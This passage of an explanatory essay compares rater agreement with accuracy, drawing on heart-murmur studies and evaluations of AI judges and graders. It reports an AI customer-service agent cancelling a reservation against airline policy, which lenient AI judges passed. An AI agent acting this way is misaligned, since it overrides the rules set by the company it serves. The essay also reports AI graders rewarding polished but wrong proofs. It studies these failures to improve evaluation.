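The listeners missed nobody with aortic stenosis. Waaler and colleagues, using a slightly different set of participants, report murmurs in 47 of 51 people with stenosis, which is still 92%. The listeners were only slightly more likely to hear a murmur in people with mitral regurgitation than in people without it. Because mitral regurgitation was also by far the most common of the three valve diseases, it lowered the overall sensitivity. A single accuracy figure for "detecting valve disease" therefore depends a good deal on which valve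 diseases are in the sample.

A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. When Davidsen and colleagues counted only distinct systolic murmurs (grade 3 or above), specificity rose to 95% but sensitivity fell to 13%. Diastolic murmurs were the most trustworthy sign. All nine people who had one also had aortic regurgitation, although it was mild in three of them. But anyone relying on diastolic murmurs would have missed 142 of the 148 cases of significant aortic regurgitation.

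Davidsen and colleagues defend the stethoscope by comparing it with other tests that general practitioners use. They note that doctors refer patients with a warning sign of cancer, although only 0.8% to 3.8% of those patients turn out to have it. This comparison makes the stethoscope look better than it is, because nearly one in five people in the Tromsø sample had valve disease, and cancer is far rarer. Their comparison with a blood test for pneumonia is fairer. At the same specificity of 79%, the blood test had a sensitivity of 59%.

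The listeners couldn't move the stethoscope or reposition the patient because they were using recordings, but an English screening study, OxVALVE, suggests that this doesn't explain their errors. In a subset of 251 people over 65 who had no symptoms and no known valve disease, one of two experienced general practitioners listened to each heart in person without knowing the echo result. Scans found significant disease in 36 people. The doctors' sensitivity was 44% and their specificity was 69%.

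Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, makes the two studies easier to compare. A perfect rater has a J of 1, and a rater whose verdicts are unrelated to the disease has a J of 0. J was 0.15 in Tromsø and 0.13 in OxVALVE. The English doctors caught more disease mainly because they reported murmurs more readily, which also led to more false alarms. They examined only 36 diseased patients, so their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and the studies may differ more than these figures suggest.

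### The same listeners agreed with each other

None of this was due to the Tromsø listeners hearing different things. Waaler and colleagues report that before the consensus meetings, the two main listeners agreed in 94.2% of recordings on whether there was a murmur (the kappa of 0.717 mentioned earlier).

Yet 45.8% of the murmurs of grade 2 or more were innocent, meaning the person had no stenosis and at most mild regurgitation. If mild regurgitation counts as disease, the figure falls to 26.9%. Davidsen and colleagues' results look worse, with no significant disease in 61% of the people who had a distinct murmur. The two papers may differ in whether they counted recordings or people. The murmur of a narrowed valve often carries to all four recording sites, so counting recordings gives stenosis more weight than counting people does.

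Waaler and colleagues then trained a program to predict the average of the two listeners' grades. They report its performance as the area under the curve (AUC) that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

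| What the program had to detect | AUC |
|---|---|
| A murmur of grade 2 or more, as graded by the listeners | 0.969 |
| Aortic stenosis on echo, mild or worse | 0.979 |
| Aortic regurgitation on echo, moderate or worse | 0.634 |
| Mitral regurgitation on echo, moderate or worse | 0.549 |

The program had learned to detect nearly the same sounds as the listeners. It could also detect stenosis, which makes a sound, but it was close to guessing on mitral regurgitation, though it did better when the leak caused symptoms. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so adjusting the threshold would not fix this. Testing the program only against the listeners would have made it look almost perfect for every fault. Developers build automated judges of AI outputs in a similar way, by training or prompting a model until it matches human grades.

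### How much agreement can disease explain?

The gap between agreement and accuracy can be calculated. Suppose two listeners have the same sensitivity, *Se*, and specificity, *Sp*, and their verdicts are independent among patients with disease and among patients without it. Let π be the prevalence of disease and *p* the share of people each listener flags.

Both listeners flag a diseased person with probability *Se*², and a healthy one with probability (1 − *Sp*)². The share of people flagged by both is therefore

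π*Se*² + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*)²

Chance alone would produce *p*², where *p* = π*Se* + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*). Subtracting *p*² from the expression above leaves π(1 − π)*J*². The share of people cleared by both exceeds chance by the same amount, so the numerator of kappa, observed minus chance agreement, is 2π(1 − π)*J*². The denominator, 1 minus chance agreement, is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing one by the other gives

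kappa = π(1 − π)*J*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

In Tromsø, the prevalence (π) was 0.188, the share flagged (*p*) was 0.234 and *J* was 0.149. With these values, the formula gives a kappa of about 0.02. If prevalence and the share flagged stayed the same, each listener would need a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 94% for shared detection of disease to produce a kappa of 0.717.

The comparison is inexact because the observed kappa of 0.717 is for single recordings, while the two-by-two table counts people and uses the verdicts from the consensus meetings. A kappa calculated per person might be somewhat different. But even the kappa of 0.46 among general practitioners in the 34-listener study is far above 0.02. Nearly all the listeners' agreement must have come from something other than significant valve disease.

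### What raters share besides the truth

Most of the agreement between listeners presumably came from the sound itself. An innocent murmur is a real sound, so two careful listeners will both hear it, and if they take it as a sign of disease, they will both be wrong for the same reason. One hint of how often this happened is that murmurs in the survey were more common in women than in men (28.1% against 17.8%), but significant disease was less common (16.6% against 21.5%). Among people with a murmur, the odds of disease were 3.3 times as high for men as for women, after adjustment for age and other factors.

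A polished layout can mislead graders of AI outputs in much the same way. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examines the mistakes of an automated proof grader. The grader sometimes gave high scores to solutions that had the sections, lemmas and final condition it expected from the rubric, but whose central mathematical claim was false. Two graders who relied on a proof's appearance would agree about such a solution, and both would be wrong.

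Raters can also agree because they all lack the evidence they need. In Tromsø, 253 people had significant valve disease but no murmur the listeners could hear. A third or fourth listener would probably have cleared most of them too. Im (2026) describes a similar failure in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. A shop's AI customer-service agent needed approval from an automated verifier before it could change a customer's order. The verifier saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one case the order's status began at character 950. It rejected a legitimate change five times because it read the same incomplete record each time, usually giving the reason that nothing confirmed the status.

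People reviewing an incomplete file have the same problem. In *OneCodeReviewBench* (2026), one of the benchmark's authors answered 150 questions about code review without seeing the stored answers, and matched 149 of them. The one mismatch occurred because the review packet omitted an exception to a rule. Other reviewers with the same packet could not have known about the exception.

Sometimes the check measures something other than what the raters were asked to judge. The Tromsø listeners judged whether there was a murmur, while the scan showed whether a valve was diseased. A listener could be right about every sound and still have a sensitivity of 35.5% for disease. The legal citation test described earlier had this fault, because it checked only that a cited clause existed, not that it supported the claim.

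*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) reports a mismatch of this kind between human reviewers and software. An AI system looked for places where a program's written specification differed from its code. In some cases, the reviewers judged whether the specification was complete, while an automated verifier checked whether the system had correctly derived the defect it reported. Scoring either against the other would have counted some sound answers as errors. The five reviewers also agreed little among themselves (kappa of 0.13 on 18 findings), partly because they had different views on what the specification should keep.

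These causes need different remedies. Raters can learn to distrust a misleading cue if somebody shows them where it fails. Training can't supply missing evidence, which raters can get only from a fuller record or another test. A mismatch of questions is a fault in the evaluation's design, and the raters may be doing their job well.

### What agreement does establish

Measuring agreement is still worthwhile, because unreliable raters cannot be accurate. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The same applies to a rater who judges the same case twice. In the 34-listener study, raters gave the same verdict both times on 83% of recordings, so they must have been wrong at least 8.5% of the time on average, whatever the right answers were.

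Low agreement shows that individual ratings are poor. Unreliable raters can still be accurate as a group if their mistakes are independent. Three such raters who are each right 70% of the time will be right 78% of the time by majority vote. But voting doesn't remove mistakes they all make.

High agreement puts no such limit on the error rate. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected more than 5,000 proofs written by AI models and had 13 judges mark them as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges separately marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues assumed that the judges made independent errors at the same rate *e*, so that two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

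0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

Assuming the judges' errors were independent gives an error rate of about 5%, which is almost the lowest possible. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, so their average error rate could not have been below 4.8%. If both had also overlooked the same flaw in another 10% of the proofs, they would still have agreed 90.4% of the time, but their average error rate would have been nearly 15%.

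The judges may have made some of the same errors. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake in the proof, and other experts are likely to overlook the same mistakes. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also read an automatic summary of each proof's possible problems. If a summary left out a flaw, both judges could be more likely to miss it. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the judges had begun to agree more with the model that wrote the summaries, and found no significant change. This is some evidence that the judges weren't just adopting the model's opinion, but the check couldn't detect flaws that the model and both judges missed.

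A model's repeated votes can also agree and be wrong. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), each proof received eight automated votes on whether it contained an error, and human annotators then examined a sample. The annotators found a substantive error in 7.5% of the proofs where all eight votes had found none. The votes were still informative, since that figure rose to 30.2% when one vote had reported an error and to 76.4% when two to seven had.

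### People who grade AI outputs, scored against known answers

Studies of human graders often report agreement but not accuracy. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether AI-written comments on research papers were correct. They agreed on 87.6% of 340 comments, with a kappa of 0.47, but the study had no answer key to show who was right. *KnowVis* (2026) had five people answer 288 checklist questions about AI-generated images. All five gave the same answer to 83% of the questions, but the paper cautions that this agreement alone does not make the answers factually correct.

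Code provides a better test because researchers can establish whether it is right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a program's result and raises an error if the check fails. The researchers paired each of 26 short functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion, both written by older OpenAI models. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one valid result.

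The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions (their specificity) and caught only 49.0% of the incorrect ones (their sensitivity). If one assertion in ten were faulty, about 7% of the assertions that programmers like these accepted would still be faulty. The programmers' confidence in their answers averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

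The gap between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it. The incorrect one rebuilt the function's answer from the first list without removing duplicates. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares it with [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the problem. At that rate, two programmers chosen at random would agree about it 82% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases both would be wrong.

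The programmers' shared mistakes included failing to recognise correct code as well as accepting bad code. For a function that matches parentheses, only 18% judged the correct assertion to be correct. Figures for single assertions are rough because each assertion had about 14 responses on average.

A smaller follow-up experiment suggests how the programmers came to agree on wrong answers. Ten more people talked through their reasoning on five of the functions. They often compared the parts of an assertion with the parts of the function's description, which works well when something is plainly missing but less well when every part seems to be there and the fault appears only on a particular input. In the main experiment, programmers who wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion took an average of 97 seconds, while those who caught the error took 123 seconds.

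In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and accuracy on the same cases. They gave 19 undergraduates AI answers to competition mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was correct. The students had passed a screening test, could earn more by being accurate, and weren't allowed scratch paper or a calculator. Each judged eight answers shown alone and another eight shown with the model's working. Three small AI models judged the same 40 answers, with and without reasoning first.

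| What the models judged from | Kappa between models and students | Models' accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.065 | 55.0% | 83.6% |
| Answer alone, after reasoning | 0.481 | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| Answer and working | 0.501 | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Answer and working, after reasoning | 0.488 | 90.8% | 80.9% |

Accuracy in the top row is low partly because the researchers chose half the answers from those that an automated judge had got wrong when it saw the answer alone. Still, agreement and accuracy rise together in the first two rows, because a judge that is wrong nearly half the time can't agree much with people who are usually right.

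In the last two rows, the models' accuracy rose by six percentage points while their agreement with the students stayed about the same. A judge scored by its agreement with people gets no credit for being right where they are wrong. A perfect judge would have matched the students on only about 81% of the answers shown to them with working, because the students were wrong about the rest. As automated judges improve, a developer who chooses between them by agreement with people may pass over the more accurate one.

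The students were slightly less accurate when they saw the model's working, although with about 150 verdicts in each condition the difference could easily be chance. Kaufman and colleagues also found that plain-language explanations brought no overall improvement. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion did gave programmers more confidence than no explanation.

### Which way the errors run

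Raters with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Im's study of AI agents shows this most clearly. Im ran 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers and can change database records. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, served as an automated judge and passed or failed each transcript. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

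Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.69) on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, then settled their differences in a meeting. The table compares several evaluators with those final labels. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, and each figure is a share of the whole set.

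| Evaluator | Same verdict as the humans | Passed, but humans failed it | Failed, but humans passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the company's policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Comparison of the final database with the correct one | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |

GPT-4.1-mini wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations. Humans failed only about 43%, so the model passed roughly 92% of the conversations they failed. Its near-perfect consistency came largely from its tendency to pass conversations. Im had shortened the transcripts in the main experiment, but giving the model the full versions made little difference.

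GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was too lenient about as often as it was too strict. When it also had the policy document, it became much stricter and failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the humans considered correct in every respect. Its agreement with the humans was then almost identical to that of GPT-4.1-mini, which passed nearly everything. A developer who saw only the 58% agreement could not tell whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

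The worst failures were changes to the database that the agent should have refused to make. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and GPT-4.1-mini passed it. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 cases of this kind that the humans confirmed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six without the policy and none with it. A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by checking whether the agent had changed the database in a task that called for no change. The rule required knowing in advance which tasks called for a change, and it couldn't check whether a permitted change was the right one.

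Im also asked whether the agent had complied with company policy, a separate question from whether it had handled the request. The four evaluators in the main experiment (GPT-4.1-mini with the policy, GPT-4.1-mini without it, the database comparison and the simple rule) matched the human labels between 59.5% and 67.2% of the time. Answering "compliant" for every conversation scored 68.8%. A score of 67% is therefore no evidence of skill when most of the cases are compliant, although the margin is small and the uncertainty too large to show that the constant answer is better.

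The human labels for policy were also the least reliable. The two annotators' kappa on this question was 0.32 before they met to clarify the criteria and labelled all 120 conversations again. Their raw agreement then rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell to 0.31 because both now labelled more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

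## Judging blind and before the check

Comparing a rater with a check is fair only if neither result has influenced the other. A doctor who has already read that a patient's aortic valve is narrow will hear the murmur more readily, and a technician who knows that the doctor heard one may look harder for a faulty valve. Either way, the doctor's listening appears more accurate than it is. Researchers guard against this by blinding, which means withholding information from the people judging, and by having raters record their verdicts before they see the check.

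### Four things to hide

| Who is blind | What they don't know | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | The result of the check | The rater leans towards the known answer |
| The person running the check | The rater's verdict | The check leans towards the rater |
| Each rater | The other raters' verdicts | Raters copy each other, so their agreement means little |
| The rater | Where the case came from | The rater judges the source's reputation or history instead of the case |

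Medical researchers have names for some of these faults. *How does study quality affect the results of a diagnostic meta-analysis?* lists the questions in QUADAS, a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic tests. Test review bias occurs when raters know the result of the check, and diagnostic review bias occurs when the person running the check knows the rater's verdict. According to EQUATOR Network's *13a. Information available to performers or readers of the index test*, diagnostic review bias makes accuracy look too high, and tests that depend on subjective interpretation are particularly prone to it.

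QUADAS also covers incorporation bias, which occurs when the verdict being tested is part of the reference standard. If a panel diagnoses valve disease partly because a doctor heard a murmur, that doctor will agree with the panel more often, even if everybody judged honestly.

Readers can look for these faults only if researchers describe who knew what. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. One is whether the people reading the test had clinical information or the reference result, and another is whether those assessing the reference standard had clinical information or the test result. Researchers often leave this out. In *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using '-Omics' Technologies*, a review of tests based on large-scale measurements of genes and other molecules, researchers reported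 whether the people reading the test were blind to the reference result in only 20 of 45 studies.

The Tromsø listeners did not know the results of the echo or any other test in the survey. They could see spectrograms, but these only displayed the same sound visually and added no information about the valve. They also classified the recordings separately before discussing them. Agreement between raters must be calculated from those separate classifications, because a consensus meeting removes the disagreements.

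The cardiologist Henrik Schirmer made the final decision on disputed recordings and also supervised the physician who assessed the scans. Davidsen and colleagues state that all four listeners were blind to the echo results, and with more than 2,000 participants, Schirmer was unlikely to recognise anyone from ten seconds of heart sounds. Still, giving the two jobs to different people would have removed this possible source of bias.

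### An estimate on paper before the scan

The listeners in Tromsø worked from recordings, so researchers could easily keep the scans from them. Blinding is harder in a clinic where the same doctor examines the patient and later sees the result. *Estimating pressure gradients by auscultation* (Kadle and Phoon, 2017) describes how Phoon, a paediatric cardiologist in New York, handled this between 1997 and 2009. The 1,193 patients had a narrowing at or near the pulmonary or aortic valve, or a hole between the two ventricles. Phoon used the murmur's pitch, loudness and length to estimate the pressure gradient, which is the difference in pressure between the two sides of the narrowing or hole.

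Phoon recorded each estimate before the scan, and the sonographer who measured the gradient didn't know the estimate. The study left out scans that Phoon had performed alone. Each estimate was a range of 5 mmHg, entered as its rounded midpoint, so "25 to 30" became 28. A written number is much harder to reinterpret after the scan than a remembered impression that the murmur sounded "fairly tight".

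Phoon may still have known some patients' old gradients, because 872 of the 1,193 had already had an echo. The estimates came within 15 mmHg of the scan for 79% of these patients, against 72% of those without an earlier echo. Knowing the old result may explain the gap, but so may age, since infants and toddlers were harder to assess and probably made up more of the first visits. Estimates for patients without an earlier echo also tracked the scans closely, so memory can't explain most of Phoon's accuracy.

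Phoon's estimates also influenced the scans they were checked against. When the estimate and the scan seemed inconsistent, the team took more images. In a baby a few days old, Phoon had estimated a gradient of 88 mmHg across a hole between the ventricles, and the technician first measured 28. Phoon's examination prompted a search for a better angle, and the recorded gradient became 48. Looking again was reasonable, because a badly angled ultrasound beam underestimates the gradient. But nobody had the same reason to look again when a low reading matched a low estimate. The extra imaging was therefore more likely to catch scan errors that made Phoon's estimates look wrong than errors that made them look right.

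### What graders of AI outputs can see

*ProactBench*, by Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), is a good example of blinding in AI evaluation. The benchmark measures whether a model identifies needs that a user implies but does not state. For example, a user who mentions loading a car for an art installation might welcome advice to pack last the things they will need first. GPT-5.4, the automated judge, marked each response as a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

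To test this judge, the researchers recruited people online to grade 60 of the same responses. Each person saw the conversation so far, the relevant details the user had disclosed, the model's response and the rubric. The researchers hid the name of the model, the judge's score and reasons, and the type of need being tested. They also shuffled the cases for each person. In medical terms, the judge was the test and the people were the reference standard, so hiding the judge's score prevented diagnostic review bias. The majority verdict matched the judge's on 29 of the 45 responses with at least three ratings.

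The benchmark also has a planning model write each rubric before the assistant responds, so nobody can loosen a criterion after reading an attractive answer. Every model tested later is graded against the same rubric.

Three weaknesses remain:

- The researchers excluded one rater for agreeing too little with the judge, under a rule they had set beforehand. This is a mild form of incorporation bias, because the judge helped to select the people who were checking it. The effect was small. Weighted kappa between individual ratings and the judge was 0.50 with the exclusion and 0.48 without it.
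- GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics as well as judging the responses. The human raters never saw its scores, but they did work from its account of what a good answer looked like. Their agreement with the judge can't show whether that account was right.
- Hiding a model's name doesn't hide its style. On responses after the user had signalled that the task was finished, GPT-5.5 led the next-best model by 25.5 percentage points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6, although the responses were the same. Harfi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may mildly favour the style of its own family. People who use one chatbot every day might recognise its style too.

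Hiding names and scores is fairly common in the AI studies described so far. Researchers are less strict about other help from a model, such as a summary or an explanation that raters read before they grade.

The evidence on how much such help shifts human grades is thin. Summaries, worked solutions and explanations had no clear overall effect on the verdicts of proof judges (Dekoninck and colleagues), students (Zhu and colleagues) or programmers (Kaufman and colleagues), though incomplete explanations made the programmers more confident. A direct test would show raters an automated verdict on a random subset of cases and hide it on the rest, but none of these studies did this.

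Such a test would need to measure more than accuracy. Suppose a rater working alone is right on 80 cases in 100, and an automated judge is right on 90. If the rater copies the judge, the rater's score will rise to 90. But the rater will agree with the judge on every case, including the ten it got wrong, and so can no longer be used to check it.

If raters see the automated score after recording each verdict, it can't influence that verdict, but it can influence later ones. In the metro kiosk study, the automated judge agreed far more with Hendriks, who saw its score after choosing each rating, than with the second annotator, who never saw one. Hendriks may have picked up the judge's standards while working through the 100 answers, or, as the benchmark's creator, may have shared them from the start. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. An evaluator who wants independent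 ratings should therefore withhold the automated scores until the rater has finished the whole batch.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

Correcting an imperfect check only where it disagrees with a rater can raise the rater's score but never lower it, though the method seems careful. A better judge decides who was right in each disagreement, and the rater's score is recalculated from the corrected record. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

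The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) shows why with an invented example. A new test and an older, imperfect one each classify 220 people. They agree on 211, calling 40 positive and 171 negative. Investigators then apply the reference standard to the nine disputed cases. It supports the new test in eight and the old test in one, so they change eight of the old test's results and recalculate.

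The example also includes the true status of all 220 people, which investigators in this position would not have.

| Measure of the new test | Against the old test | After correcting the disputes | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall match | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Positives it caught | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |
| Negatives it cleared | 171 of 176 (97.2%) | 174 of 174 (100%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |

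The correction made the sensitivity estimate worse, raising it from 90.9% to 97.8% when the true figure was 86.3%. Both tests were wrong about seven people, including six who had the condition but tested negative on both. The investigators missed these errors because they didn't recheck people when the tests agreed.

The recalculated figures can't fall, no matter how good or bad the better judge is, because disagreements can become agreements but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the result. In this example, a coin flip would favor the new test in four or five of the nine disputes, raising the overall match from 95.9% to about 98%.

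Published studies show the same upward movement. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, the sensitivity of a test for the bacterium *Chlamydophila pneumoniae* rose from 91% to 100%, and its specificity from 96% to 100%, after the researchers retested the disputed specimens. The revised table also shows 14 specimens positive on both methods, up from 10, although only three had been disputed.

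Investigating disagreements is still useful because it can reveal faulty equipment or an unclear rubric. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what an investigation of its disputed results found, but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. The FDA advises investigators who want to estimate accuracy to use a true reference standard and to apply it to at least some of the cases on which the two methods agreed.

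### Forty disputed proofs

A study of AI proof graders shows how easily the same problem could arise in AI evaluation. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with human experts on 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems. The experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Under the strictest rule, a proof passed only if all three models passed it.

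The models' joint verdict matched the human one on 879 proofs and differed on 121. The models passed 45 proofs that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. Grayzel gave 40 of the disputed proofs to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without showing it the human grade or the other models' scores.

| Dispute | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
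| Models passed, human failed | 25 of 45 | 10 | 15 |
| Models failed, human passed | 15 of 76 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 of 121 | 18 | 22 |

Grayzel did not use these results to revise the totals, and concluded that they did not vindicate the inexpensive models. Applying the rates in the table to all 121 disputes would move about 59 of them to the models' side and raise their match from 87.9% to 93.8%. Flipping a coin for each dispute would raise it to about 94%, so almost all of the apparent improvement would come from the method.

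A fair re-check would also have to cover the 879 proofs on which both sides agreed, 265 that both passed and 614 that both failed. If GPT-5.5 had rejected 6.7% of these shared verdicts, the whole gain would have disappeared, and the models would have matched GPT-5.5 on 87.9% of proofs. A sample of 40 agreed verdicts would be too small to rule this out, because even if GPT-5.5 upheld all of them, the true rejection rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

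A fair re-check would therefore draw a larger random sample from each of the four groups (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of dispute) and weight each group in proportion to its size. It would also mix agreed and disputed proofs so that the human expert can't tell which are in dispute. An expert who receives only disputed proofs knows that someone has doubted each one, and may search for flaws more aggressively than usual.

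The re-grader also needs to be better than the graders it corrects. GPT-5.5 used the same instructions as the inexpensive models, which allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7. Yet in 32 of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, the human had given a 4 or 5. A model that judged such a proof mostly right but incomplete had to choose between a clear fail and a pass. Other disputes were about convention, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Grayzel didn't give the models the benchmark's marking scheme for each problem. Experts using the marking scheme and the full scale would make a stronger reference standard, though their judgements could still be wrong.

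### What blinding costs

The missing marking scheme also shows that withholding information can do harm. A doctor normally knows whose heart they are listening to. Among the Tromsø participants with a murmur, a woman under 70 with no previous heart attack had about a 10% chance of significant valve disease, while a man of 70 or over with a previous heart attack had a 67% chance. The same sound should therefore lead to different decisions for these two patients.

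*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains that context can help or mislead someone reading a dental test. Some results can't be interpreted correctly without it, but a reader who assumes a false link between a symptom and a disease will make more mistakes. In an example of excessive blinding from the review of "-omics" studies, investigators used a genetic test to identify where a cancer had started, without knowing the patient's sex or what the tumour looked like under a microscope. A clinician would have known both, so the study may not show how well the test works in practice.

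Doctors still have a reason to keep a murmur verdict separate from the patient's history. A doctor who knows that a patient is an elderly man who has had a heart attack may be more willing to call a doubtful noise a murmur. If someone then combines that verdict with the patient's age and history to estimate the chance of disease, they count the same facts twice.

Graders of AI outputs often need context too. A rater has to read the company's policy to tell whether a customer-service agent should have cancelled a booking. But context can also move a rater's threshold. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol became much stricter once it had the policy.

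Evaluators can measure such effects by collecting two grades from each rater. The rater first grades the output with only the information the task requires, and locks in that grade. The evaluator then reveals the extra context, such as the user's history or a model's explanation, and the rater grades the output again. Comparing both grades with the reference standard shows whether the context made the rater more accurate. If the second grade is closer to the automated judge's verdict but not to the reference standard, the rater has probably just been persuaded.

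## What raters learn from seeing the confirmed answer

Raters may judge the next case better if they see the confirmed answer after each verdict. Doctors get this feedback when they listen to a heart and then look at the scan, but people who grade AI outputs often don't. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people had judged longer machine-written texts. Only 22% of the papers described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements, and most of those procedures aimed at consistency rather than accuracy.

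### One doctor, ten years apart

The pressure estimates that Phoon wrote down before each scan also show how one doctor improved. Kadle and Phoon compared the estimates for the first 151 patients with those for the most recent 297.

| | 1997–98 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimate and scan | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Line of best fit (mmHg) | scan = 0.99 × estimate + 7.1 | scan = 1.01 × estimate + 1.9 |
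| Likely scan reading when Phoon estimated 40 | 47 | 42 |

In the early years, Phoon's estimates were typically about 7 mmHg lower than the scan's. Adding 7 to each estimate would have corrected that error. Ten years later, the gap had shrunk to about 2 mmHg.

The correlation measures how closely the estimates and the scans rise and fall together, so adding a constant to the estimates doesn't change it. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in scan readings that the estimates account for. That share rose from 71% to 85%, so the unexplained part roughly halved. Phoon may have heard more, or made better use of the same sounds. Phoon relied at first on the murmur's pitch, and added loudness and length with experience.

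Individual estimates were still rough. Across all 1,193 patients, 45% of the estimates were within 5 mmHg of the scan measurement and 78% were within 15 mmHg. The errors had a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, so if they followed a bell curve, about one estimate in 15 was off by more than 30 mmHg.

Kadle and Phoon credit the improvement to the scans, "presumably by providing feedback to the examiner", but the study had no comparison group, so other explanations are possible. Phoon had finished specialist training only 18 months before it began, and ten years of practice might improve any young cardiologist even without scans. The mix of patients may also have changed. Phoon came within 15 mmHg for 89% of patients with a narrowed pulmonary valve but only 70% of those with a hole between the ventricles, so a shift towards easier cases would raise the correlation even if Phoon learned nothing.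 If the later group included more returning patients, Phoon may also have remembered some of their old readings.

The record covers one doctor, although Kadle and Phoon say that several others have learned the technique to some degree. It shows that a listener can become very accurate while checking each estimate against a scan, even though the scan was occasionally less accurate than the estimate. Finding out how much the checking helped would require a study in which only half the doctors saw the scans.

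### Three things called calibration

The two improvements in Phoon's estimates are different kinds of learning, and people who talk about "calibrating" raters may mean either of them, or something else again:

- **A common threshold.** Raters need the same strength of evidence before they say yes.
- **Confidence that matches frequency.** Of the cases to which a rater gives a 70% chance of being faulty, about 70% are faulty.
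- **Better discrimination.** Raters get better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

A rater can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. About 19% of the Tromsø participants had significant valve disease. A doctor who gave every participant a 19% chance of having it would have been well calibrated, but would not have distinguished the sick from the healthy.

Signal detection theory puts numbers on the difference between threshold and discrimination. It assumes that every heart leaves the listener with an impression of disease, which may be weak or strong. Impressions of healthy hearts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of diseased hearts follow a curve of the same shape, shifted upwards by a distance called d′ ("d prime"). The listener reports disease whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold *t*. This gives

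specificity = Φ(*t*)

sensitivity = Φ(d′ − *t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If z is the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a position on the curve, then

*t* = z(specificity)

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

When d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the listener is guessing. With the threshold halfway between the curves, sensitivity and specificity are both 69% when d′ is 1 and both 84% when d′ is 2. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other without changing d′.

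### Fourteen general practitioners and an algorithm

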